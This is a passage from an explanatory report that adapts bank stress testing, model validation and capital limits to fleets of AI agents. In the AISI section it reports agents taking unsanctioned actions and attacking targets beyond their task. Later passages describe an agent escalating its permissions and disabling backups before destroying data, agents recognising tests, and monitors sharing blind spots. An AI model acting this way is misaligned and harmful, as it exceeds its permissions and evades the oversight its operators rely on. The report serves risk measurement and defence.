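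Simple indicators can compensate for some of these gaps. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failures usually followed rising loan losses, weakening solvency and growing reliance on expensive funding. A bank in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on such funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years. In the modern data, a model based on public accounts ranked a failing bank as riskier than a surviving one more than 90% of the time. The paper did not compare these results with stress tests. A fleet operator could similarly track simple signs of trouble between tests, such as a rising share of blocked actions.

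### Transparency and gaming

Banks had long complained that models they could not see determined how much capital they had to hold. In 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. It also invited public comment on its models and scenarios in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), and froze the buffers until 2027 so it could take the comments into account. The freeze prevented 16 banks from getting a lower buffer, according to the Risk.net analysis, and kept First Citizens, whose capital ratio fell by 4.5 points in the 2026 test, from getting a higher one.

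The Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. The Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* sets out the main changes:

- The Federal Reserve will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
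- Each bank with a large trading book will face two market shocks a year, and the one that costs it more will count.
- From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results, if it took both tests.

The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone could do this. If a bank's results in three successive years are X₁, X₂ and X₃, the latest change in a one-year requirement is X₃ − X₂, and the change in the two-year average is (X₃ − X₁)/2. When results vary independently from year to year, the change in the average is typically half as large. But if a bank really becomes riskier, the average reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

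The argument for disclosing a model is that outsiders can find its errors only if they can see it, and that banks can plan better when they understand their requirements. But a bank can also use the information to hold assets whose risk the model underestimates. In 2019, the Federal Reserve itself warned that full disclosure could lead banks to make similar changes, making their holdings more correlated, and to copy its models instead of building their own. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, said they would significantly weaken the stress test and leave the system relying on a test without credibility.

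Banks also had about two months to adjust their positions before the 2026 test measured them. The Federal Reserve proposed the scenarios in October 2025 and adopted them with few changes, and the test used positions from the end of December. The final rules change the calendar, and the second market shock makes it harder for banks to prepare by planning for a single set of price moves.

An operator of AI agents can publish the method, the definition of failure and the limit, but withhold the exact scenarios until the developer has finished training the model, then release them so that others can check the work. The operator should not copy the averaging. If 2% of instances fail with the old model and 10% with its replacement, the 6% average understates the failure rate of the fleet, which now runs on the replacement.

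### A forward test for a fleet

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents maintains a company's customer accounts, and the operator wants to know how much damage one wrong line in a shared instruction file could do. A failure here is an agent deleting a live account. The figures are illustrative.

1. Choose a trigger that reaches many agents at once, and state what else goes wrong with it. Here the line labels live accounts as test data. The alerting service is down at the same time, so the operator needs 30 minutes to stop the fleet.
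2. Fix the fleet's size and permissions. Of the 10,000 agents, 2,000 can delete accounts. Each of them handles an affected account about once an hour, so there are about 1,000 encounters with the trigger in 30 minutes.
3. Run a sample. The operator runs 200 isolated instances in each of five versions of the scenario, which differ in the wording of the line and the rest of the file. The shares that delete the account are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%.
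4. Scale up each version separately. With 1,000 encounters, the five versions produce 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 deletions.
5. Add second-round effects, meaning the further harm that follows from the first failures.
6. Compare the result with a limit set beforehand.

Step 4 preserves the dependence between agents. All the agents read the same file, so they all get the same version, and the worst version has a deletion rate of 20%, or 200 deletions. With only 200 runs per version, the 95% interval for that rate is about 15% to 26%, or 150 to 260 deletions. Pooling the runs would give an average rate of 6%, or 60 deletions, and treating the agents as independent would then give a 99.9% worst case of about 85.

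For step 5, the operator repeats the worst version with instances that can read one another's work. If this doubles the failure rate, the 200 deletions become 400. The connected group has to be large enough, because contagion has a threshold, which Nagaraj and Lee show depends on how the agents are linked. Suppose each failing agent passes its mistake to 2% of the agents it can reach. In a test group of 20, that is fewer than 0.4 agents on average, and the mistake soon dies out. In a group of 100, it is about two, and the mistake can spread through much of the group.

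Second-round effects are a known gap in bank tests as well. The Federal Reserve's main test mostly leaves out the losses that one bank's forced sales cause at others, because it projects each bank's losses separately. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would react to a market shock, then examined how their combined reactions would affect markets. A fleet operator can observe such reactions directly. For example, agents that notice missing accounts may restore old copies over newer ones, and these errors belong in the total too.

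In step 6, suppose the limit is 100 deletions, the most that staff can repair in a day. The fleet exceeds it four times over. The operator should set the limit before seeing the result, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the test produces. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose a similar rule for regulators, who would compare developers' risk estimates with predefined tolerance thresholds.

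A bank that falls short in a stress test can raise capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no equivalent of capital for harm caused by agents, so containment has to take its place. An operator whose fleet falls short has to change what the agents can reach or how quickly it can stop them, and then run the test again.

### A reverse test

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would produce it. UK regulators have required many financial firms to do this since 2010. A firm has to identify what would make its business unviable, then judge how likely that is and what it could do about it.

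For the fleet above, the number of deletions is

D = E × (T/60) × f × m,

where E is the number of agents that can delete accounts, T is the response delay in minutes, f is the share of encounters that end in a deletion, and m is the multiplier for second-round effects. The forward test gave 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 400. The reverse test sets D to the limit of 100 and solves for the delay, T = 6,000/(E × f × m). With m = 2, the results are:

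| Share that acts on the trigger | Delay with 2,000 exposed agents | Delay with 500 exposed agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 37.5 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 20% | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 100% | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to respond to an alert even on a good day, any trigger that 20% of agents act on would take the present fleet past the limit without an unusual outage. At that delay, even 15% is enough, so the operator should search for any shared file, tool or update that could trigger that share of agents.

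A faster response stops helping when even one action is unacceptable, such as one that permanently destroys a medical archive. If D = 1, the 20% trigger allows a delay of only 4.5 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result for a model in which review cannot intercept an irreversible action. In that model, only measures taken beforehand can change the probability that the action eventually happens, and monitoring or intervening while the agents run has no effect on it.

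The reverse test does not give the probability of the combinations it finds. It also depends on the formula, so it will miss any cause of harm the formula leaves out. Its advantage over the forward test is that the operator cannot get a reassuring result by choosing a mild scenario.

### What the UK AI Security Institute's results measure

Some published figures resemble fleet stress results but measure something narrower. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). In September, it reported on a simulation in which agents could attack targets outside their assigned task without being asked to. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The earlier GPT-5.6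 Sol did so in 6.3%.

All three figures are rates per run under severe conditions that the testers created. They are serious findings about how these models can behave, but like any average rate, they cannot be used to estimate joint failure. Suppose 122 runs covered 12 situations, with about ten runs in each, and ten runs failed. Failures spread over ten situations would suggest that roughly 8% of a fleet might fail in any of them, while ten failures in one situation would suggest that nearly the whole fleet would fail there and hardly any of it elsewhere.

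The figures also don't show how often such conditions occur in ordinary work or how many agents would meet them at once. An operator could use 29.2% for f in the formula above if its agents faced the same situation with the same safeguards off. With 10,000 agents exposed, that would mean 2,920 harmful actions, compared with 630 at the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 50 exposed, it would mean about 15. The operator would have to supply the number exposed, and the result could still be wrong if the agents had behaved differently because they recognised a test.

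### Proposals for AI stress tests

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test" for financial markets, meaning one concerned with the whole system rather than a single firm. It would include scenarios in which many AI models receive the same misleading signal, measure how similar the models are, include scenarios with second-round effects, and require extra capital from firms whose models are highly correlated. They point out that existing stress tests use economic scenarios and do not assess correlated failures of AI models.

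The proposal is one paragraph long and has no detailed scenarios, pass mark or trial run. It concerns AI systems that trade. In Meng and Chen's model, the danger comes from feedback, because AI predictions influence the market values they are meant to forecast. Meng and Chen want supervisors to track an index equal to φ × ρ × β, where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ measures the similarity of their signals, and β is the strength of the feedback. They estimate these at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12. They also estimate that AI use increases extreme losses by 18% to 54%.

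That index would not work for a fleet of agents, because it is zero whenever β is zero, however similar the models are. Agents that delete accounts can fail together without any feedback from market prices. The estimates are uncertain even for trading, because Meng and Chen infer much of the similarity from investors' quarterly holdings reports, and holdings can converge for reasons other than AI.

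In their simulations, a rule that slowed down some traders made extreme outcomes worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. A stress test for a fleet should therefore include the emergency controls, since stopping some agents could overload the rest.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. No authority appears to have published results from a stress test of correlated failures among AI agents.

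The closest precedent may be a 2024 test in which the European Central Bank asked 109 banks to suppose that a cyberattack had got past all their defences and corrupted the databases of their main systems. The banks described how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery. The exercise did not directly change capital requirements. A supervisor could similarly assume that a harmful instruction has already reached a company's fleet of agents, and measure how long the company takes to stop the agents and restore what they damaged.

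## Having the risk model challenged by independent people

Every figure in a stress test depends on choices, such as which conditions to test and how much correlation to assume. In a company that runs AI agents, the team that wants to run more of them often makes these choices, and a low risk estimate lets it do so. Banks have the same conflict of interest, because a lower risk estimate frees capital for trading. In April 2011, US regulators responded with guidance on model risk that bankers usually call SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

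### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, identify two sources of model risk in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A model can contain a mistake, such as bad data or a faulty formula. A sound model can also do harm if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, an operator would misuse a correlation estimated from agents that can only read files by applying it to agents that can delete them.

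The regulators expected banks to do four main things:

- Keep an inventory of the models they use, are developing or have recently retired.
- Review whether each model is conceptually sound, which means checking its theory, assumptions and data and comparing it with alternatives.
- Monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- Compare its estimates with what actually happened.

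They also told banks to consider model risk in aggregate, because several models can rely on the same assumption or data and be wrong at the same time. An operator of AI agents has the same problem if it uses one set of test conditions to estimate both how often agents fail and how often the monitor catches them. A condition missing from the set makes both estimates too optimistic.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These reviewers need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they work separately from the developers and their pay does not depend on approving the model. Competence means enough technical skill to find errors, and influence means enough authority and support from senior managers to get them fixed.

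The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a model's users are poor substitutes for independent reviewers because they seldom dispute a result that benefits them. The managers of a fleet likewise have little reason to question an estimate that lets them double their number of agents, though they will probably question one that forces them to switch off half.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses came a year after the guidance and show that a bank can have a review procedure without effective challenge. In January 2012, the bank's model reviewers approved a new VaR model for the London portfolio, and the reported VaR fell by about half. JPMorgan's own inquiry reported in 2013 that staff had copied data into the model's spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The reviewers knew of some operational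 flaws but approved the model, possibly because the trading unit was pressing them to decide quickly.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the concern about models that share assumptions, but it leaves banks much more discretion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two versions. The main differences are:

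| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and most rule-based software |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice, including on pay | Enough independence "to maintain objectivity" |
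| Legal force | Non-binding, but written as supervisory expectations | Explicitly non-binding, with no supervisory criticism for departing from it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management.

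The SR 26-2 guidance excludes the agents, but probably not a statistical estimate of how many of them could fail together. The one-factor formula applies statistical theory to data and produces a number, which fits the new definition of a model. A large bank that used the formula to decide how many agents to run would therefore have good reason to validate it under the guidance.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin released the same day, the agencies promised to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for banks, still described the request as planned.

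The UK and Canada have taken a broader approach. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own principles to banks that have permission to calculate capital with internal models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so the principles can cover AI systems that produce text or decisions. Canada's Guideline E-23 explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and from May 2027 it will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, whatever their size. Both frameworks require independent validation, but neither includes a method for estimating joint failure among agents.

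### Counting the exceptions

The most direct challenge to a risk estimate is backtesting, which compares past estimates with what happened. A bank compares each day's trading loss with the one-day 99% VaR it calculated beforehand. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. Banks test a one-day figure rather than a ten-day one because a trading year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods.

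With a correct model, 250 trading days should produce about 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones. The middle columns below give the probability of each zone for a correct model and for one whose exceptions occur twice as often as they should:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) | Added to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
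| 0 to 4 (green) | 89% | 44% | Nothing |
| 5 to 9 (yellow) | 11% | 53% | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 3% | 1.00 |

The Committee's current rules keep the zones but use a multiplier of 1.5 and add at most 0.5 to it. A year of data is weak evidence even at the 99% level, because the faulty model still falls in the green zone 44% of the time.

At the 99.9% level, a correct estimate should produce an average of 0.25 exceptions over 250 periods, with a 78% chance of none. If the worst case is exceeded five times as often as the operator claims, the chance of none is still 29%, so a clean record is weak evidence that the estimate is correct. A single exception is also weak evidence of an error, because a correct estimate produces at least one 22% of the time.

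As with test conditions, ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean periods. If each period is a day, that takes more than eight years, but the operator may replace its model every four months. Counting by the hour would give about 2,900 periods in four months, but the hours are not independent because an outage or a faulty instruction file can last all day. If conditions change once a day, four months contain only about 120 independent periods.

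Backtesting can still expose a badly wrong correlation. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-agent fleet assumes a latent correlation of 0.1 and so claims a 99.9% worst case of 130 failures. If the true correlation is 0.3, the fleet will exceed 130 failures in about 1.25% of periods instead of 0.1%. Over 250 periods, the chance of two or more such periods is about 82%, compared with 2.6% if the claim were correct.

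An operator can also test the middle of the forecast, where there is far more data. A typical period has five or six failures if the latent correlation is 0.1, but about one if it is 0.3. An operator who knows the average failure rate could distinguish the two correlations with a few weeks of logs.

Neither test would detect a flaw that makes every agent fail at once in 0.05% of periods. Such a flaw has an 88% chance of not appearing in 250 periods, and until it appeared, the fleet's record would match a forecast that ignored it.

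### When several teams model the same thing

A reviewer cannot confirm a risk estimate from historical data, so they need to know how much it depends on who calculates it. The best evidence from banking is the Basel Committee's 2013 comparison, in which 17 large banks with specialist staff valued identical hypothetical portfolios. Their results varied more for complex positions than for simple ones, and most for the correlation trading models behind the comprehensive risk measure.

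On the broadest portfolio, one bank's model left about three times as much risk after diversification as another's. A supervisor who saw only the lower figure could not know that the models differed so much.

The same can happen with a fleet, even if everyone agrees on the data. As shown earlier, an average of 10 failures per period and an outcome correlation of about 0.01 fit very different patterns of failure. Three teams with the same logs could therefore report:

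| Assumption | 99.9% worst case |
|---|---|
| A normally distributed common factor | About 390 failures |
| One bad period in ten, with about 100 failures, and none in the others | About 124 failures |
| Independent failures, plus a failure of the whole fleet once in 100,000 periods | About 21 failures |

The team with the lowest figure assumed the most destructive event, which is too rare to affect a 99.9% VaR. A reader who saw only the three results would probably rank the fleets in the wrong order.

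An operator should give the same logs to at least two teams that cannot see each other's work, and report both results with their assumptions. If the results differ widely, the data do not determine the answer. Similar results are less informative, because both teams may have learned the same standard method, and banks before 2008 also agreed with one another about correlation.

### A validation file for a fleet

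An operator can combine these checks in a short file that travels with the estimate. Here is an illustrative one for the 10,000-agent fleet:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of agent operations, with a named validator who reports to someone else and can block the estimate's use |
| Purpose | To decide how many agents may hold permission to delete records at the same time |
| Data | 600 conditions with 200 isolated runs each, on the current model version |
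| Dependence assumption | One normally distributed common factor, with an outcome correlation of 0.01 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.03) |
| Result | 390 failures in the 99.9% worst case, with a planning figure of 740 from the top of the interval |
| Alternatives tried | 124 failures with one bad period in ten, and 21 with a very rare failure of the whole fleet |
| Known limits | No fleet-wide failure in the data, no test with more than 100 connected agents, and some signs that agents recognise tests |
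| Events that force a revision | A new model version, permission, tool or shared instruction file, a change to the monitor, 20% more agents, or two exceptions in 250 periods |

The purpose entry helps prevent misuse. The estimate counts failures but does not measure how much each one costs, so an insurer could not use it to set a price. The data entry shows a validator that all the runs used isolated agents, so the result excludes any harm the agents cause by influencing one another.

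Revision events matter more for a fleet than for most bank models. A new model version can suddenly change the failure rate and the correlation, and a new permission can make a harmless mistake destructive even if the model doesn't change. After such an event, the operator should stop using the old estimate. It can assume that every exposed agent fails until the validator approves a new estimate.

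Sometimes an operator cannot wait for validation, for example when a new version fixes a serious security flaw. The Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided the bank explains the model's limitations to the people involved and considers extra controls. A fleet operator could first install the new version on 200 agents, with delete permission switched off, and extend it to more agents once the validator has finished.

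Many operators rent their model from a developer and cannot inspect its training data or code. Banks have the same problem with purchased models, and the agencies advise them to learn what they can about the design and check the results themselves. An operator can run its own test conditions on a rented model, but it also needs a contract that requires the developer to announce every change. Otherwise the developer could update the model and make the file obsolete without the operator noticing.

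### Shared misses and the beta factor

Validation takes skilled staff and many hours, so operators will be tempted to give the work to AI reviewers. AI review helps only if it catches errors that the fleet and its developers missed. Engineers measure common-cause failure with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backups.

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that stops both, the common cause stops both pumps 0.1% of the time, about ten times as often. A third pump would not help when the common cause occurs.

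Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to audits of AI agents. In their model, all reviewers miss a fault for a shared reason with probability γ. Otherwise each one misses it independently with probability q. The chance that a fault escapes k reviewers is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

A single reviewer's total miss rate is p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and the beta factor is γ/p. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a beta factor of about 0.46 for reviewers built on models from different companies. They compare this with the range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 that the engineering standard IEC 61508 gives for varied electronic safety equipment.

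If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the beta factor is 0.46, two reviewers together miss 4.9% and nine still miss 4.6%. If the reviewers were independent, two would miss 1% and nine would miss about one in a billion.

### Where the 0.46 comes from

Nobody measured the 0.46 in an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived it from an experiment on a different task, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran on nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The steps from that experiment to the beta factor are:

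| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of the nine judges | 28% to 36% | Measured by Kohli |
| Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.391 | Measured by Kohli |
| Effective independent votes, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) | 2.18 | Calculated by Kohli |
| Correlation implied by two votes out of nine | 0.44 | Calculated by Ghanem and Al-Bander from the rounded figure |
| Chance that one reviewer misses a fault | 10% | Assumed by Ghanem and Al-Bander |
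| Chance of a miss that all reviewers share | 4.6% | Calculated from their model |
| Beta factor, 4.6% ÷ 10% | 0.46 | Calculated from their model |

The assumed 10% matters little, since the same formula gives a beta factor of about 0.49 with Kohli's own correlation and error rates. A more important assumption is that shared misses come from a single cause that makes every reviewer miss the fault at once. Faults may instead differ in difficulty, so that more reviewers miss the harder ones but few faults are missed by every reviewer.

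Ghanem and Al-Bander now call 0.46 an upper bound, after Taiko Toeda replicated their calculations and pointed out that a model with smoothly varying difficulty fits the same correlation and miss rate. In that model, nine reviewers miss only 0.94% of faults instead of 4.6%. Finding out which model is right requires data on three or more reviewers who examined the same faults, because correlations between pairs of reviewers are not enough.

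Kohli's experiment had nine judges, which allows a rough check. Under the shared-cause model, all nine would have been wrong on at least 16% of the items, but they were all wrong on 5.1%. Dividing 5.1% by the average error rate of about 32% gives a beta factor of at most about 0.16 for that task, roughly a third of the figure from the formula. This is still about three times the top of the engineering range, although mistakes about sentences are hard to compare with failures of safety equipment.

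### What AI reviewers can contribute

Even with the lower figure, the judges were not independent. Nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but these nine were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two related tasks the best judge did better than the panel.

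Several obvious remedies failed. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, partly because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added very little.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result: ten judges with open weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. The effective number of votes therefore depends on the panel and the task, and an operator should measure it for its own reviewers by planting known faults in its test files.

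People also make correlated mistakes, but Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is biased towards people because human votes also determined which answers counted as correct.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the fleet is the worst choice because, like a monitor on that model, it can share the fleet's flaws. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much this could matter in three illustrative audits. They chose the inputs themselves, so the results follow from their model and are not measured detection rates:

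- An internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs. It finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that such logs can show, and none of those that involve altered logs or collusion between agents. The 5.9% varies from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs.
- An outside firm uses the same model family, but with records that nobody can alter unnoticed. For the hardest type of fault it finds and reports 8.9%.
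- An internal team uses other companies' models, rule-based checks and well-protected records. For the hardest type of fault it reaches 51.6%, or 30.6% if the rule-based checks help only with the faults they directly test.

On these assumptions, an operator gains more from changing the reviewer's model than from changing the reviewer's employer. But the assumptions leave out faults that the human auditors find themselves, so they probably understate the value of a good outside firm.

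AI reviewers can still help check a fleet estimate by proposing conditions that the testers forgot, searching incident reports for similar failures and trying to rebuild the result from the written description. An ordinary program should recalculate the correlation from the raw logs because it doesn't have a language model's blind spots, though it will repeat any errors in the logs.

None of this gives an AI reviewer influence, which the 2011 guidance treats as essential. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol requires that a named person issue the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it. For a fleet of agents, that person also needs the power to delay a new model version or remove permissions.

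### What developers and lawmakers require

In 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that developers' published risk estimates mostly measured what a model can do, which is only one input to the risk of harm. They also found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tended to overlook dependence between events. They suggest that regulators require developers to model this dependence and have independent experts audit the work. Anthropic rebuilt its safety policy around regular risk reports in February 2026, but no developer appears to have published an estimate of how many instances of one model could fail together.

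In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could be competent and well informed, but their incentives would depend on who pays them and who can dismiss them, and their influence would depend on whether they can delay a release. The pledges, as reported, do not mention joint failure.

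Audits under state laws, such as those in Illinois and California, will cover a fleet-wide estimate of joint failure only if the auditor's standard includes one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, but it lets them choose the method. Neither SB 53 nor US banking guidance calls for a fleet-wide estimate, so the companies that run the agents currently decide whether to produce one.

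Embedded evaluators may be best placed to change this, because they could see records that developers rarely release. They would need the number of instances running in each period, the number that failed, and the outages, updates and shared instructions that affected them. With those records, they could calculate an outcome correlation without running new tests and check whether the developer's estimate is consistent with it.

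## Setting floors and limits that hold when the model is wrong

An evaluator with complete records can still approve a wrong risk estimate. Bank regulators therefore also use limits that do not depend on the bank's estimate of correlation, or that restrict how far the estimate can lower the bank's capital requirement. These limits are crude, but they still apply when the model is wrong.

### Four limits in banking

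The narrowest of these limits was the Basel Committee's floor on the comprehensive risk measure for correlation trading. It was 8% of the standard charge, so a bank with a standard charge of $500 million had to hold at least $40 million. The floor stopped only extreme underestimates. If the bank needed $400 million and its model gave $60 million, the floor made no difference.

The output floor covers all of a bank's internal models together. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standard methods, and it must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard methods give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the floor raises its requirement from $5 billion to $7.25 billion.

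The leverage ratio does not use risk estimates. A bank's core capital must equal at least 3% of its total exposure, so a bank with $1,000 billion of assets needs at least $30 billion of core capital, whether those assets are government bonds or risky loans.

Large-exposure limits stop a bank from depending too much on one borrower. A bank can lend no more than 25% of its core capital to a single counterparty, or to a group whose members control or depend on one another. For a bank with $30 billion of core capital, the limit is $7.5 billion. The largest banks face a limit of 15% on their exposures to each other.

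| Limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Floor under the comprehensive risk measure | Survives only where the older market-risk rules still apply |
| Output floor | 55% in the European Union, rising to 72.5% in 2030; due to start in the UK in January 2027; paused at 67.5% in Canada |
| Leverage ratio | In force, though US regulators reduced the extra amount for the largest banks from April 2026 |
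| Large-exposure limits | Part of the international standards since 2019 |

The main argument for such limits is that banks choose their own models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions, and that the output floor was part of the regulators' response. Once a bank reaches the floor, a more optimistic model can't lower its risk-weighted assets any further. The floor also limits the damage from honest mistakes, such as estimating a correlation from calm years.

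The floor still leaves gaps because it applies to the bank's total. Suppose two portfolios each have standard risk-weighted assets of $50 billion, and the bank's models give $25 billion for one and $50 billion for the other. The total of $75 billion is above the floor, so the bank can use half the standard figure for one portfolio without triggering it. Large-exposure limits leave a different gap, because a hundred unrelated borrowers can each be well within the limit and still default in the same recession.

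The main argument against simple limits is that they can encourage risk-taking. If the risk-based requirement is 10% for ordinary loans and zero for government bonds, the bank with $1,000 billion of government bonds and $30 billion of capital can replace $300 billion of the bonds with loans without needing more capital. US regulators gave a related reason for relaxing the leverage ratio, saying it discouraged large banks from holding and trading government debt. Regulators therefore use the leverage ratio alongside risk-based requirements, so that each limits the mistakes the other allows.

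### Whether agent harm has an equivalent of capital

All these limits work by making a bank hold more capital, or by limiting losses to what its capital can absorb. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agent harm has no equivalent of capital, for three reasons:

- **No common unit.** In one session, an agent might leak a password, send a payment to the wrong account and break a legal rule. Converting all three into dollars requires a value judgement that the total then hides.
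- **No interchangeable buffer.** A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source. Containment is specific. An hour of human review cannot replace a missing backup, and its effect depends on how busy the reviewers are.
- **No repair of irreversible harm.** A later payment can make good a financial loss, but no reserve can make leaked data secret again.

They conclude that an operator's risk cannot be a single number. They replace the number with the set of containment arrangements that would make the fleet acceptable. They also compare bank practice with its closest equivalents for agents:

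| Bank practice | Equivalent for agents | Nagaraj and Lee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams to run, control and audit a risk; a model inventory; a review of each model's design | The same teams; a register of agents; a review of containment | Transfers |
| Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring | Independent attempts to make agents misbehave; system logs | Transfers partly, because attackers adapt and agents may recognise tests |
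| Expected loss as a product of three factors | Probability of a harmful action × severity × reach | The structure transfers, but the factors rise together |
| One-factor credit model | A trigger shared by many agents | Transfers |
| Reverse stress testing | Working back from a catastrophe to its causes | Matters more than in banking |
| Diversification | Running many agents | Fails when they share a model |
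| Capital | Containment | Does not transfer |

These judgements rest on argument, since nobody has tried the practices on a real fleet and compared the results. The judgement on capital is too strong for financial harm. If agents issue wrong refunds, the company can hold a reserve. Nagaraj and Lee calculate one in the example described earlier, at $782 for each of 256 agents on a shared model, or about $200,000 in total.

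Liability also covers injuries that nobody can undo, because courts award damages for them. The prospect of paying gives an operator a reason to be careful, but a company with $50 million of assets that causes $1 billion of harm can pay for only 5% of it.

Insurance can fill some of this gap, but the insurer faces the correlation problem. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If claims are independent, the 99.9% worst case is about 21 claims, or $21 million. If every company uses the same AI model and the latent correlation is 0.3, the worst case is about 224 claims, or $224 million. The insurer needs enough capital to pay claims in such a year, and it has to estimate the correlation to know how much.

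The claim about irreversible harm assumes that review cannot intercept the action. But many harmful actions need several reversible steps first. An agent might have to find a password, extend its own permissions and switch off a backup before it can destroy a database. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each of these three steps, 12.5% of attempts reach the database, compared with 50% if a monitor that misses one step always misses the other two.

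Part of the disagreement is about what "prevention" means. Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory human approval as prevention, because the agent cannot complete the action alone. By that definition, a monitor that holds each action until the action passes a check is also prevention, while one that sends an alert afterwards is detection.

Detection can also protect the rest of the fleet after the first failure. Suppose a fault would make 5,000 agents delete one record each, at an even rate over an hour. If the operator notices and halts the fleet after six minutes, the agents delete about 500 records instead of 5,000. Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model doesn't include such a sequence of failures, and they acknowledge that it only roughly represents the race between harm and response. Their argument therefore holds for the first irreversible action but is weaker for the thousands that might follow.

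### The floor under irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee also derive a formula for how much irreversible harm remains in a very large fleet. The formula extends their earlier result on common shocks by showing which controls reduce the harm.

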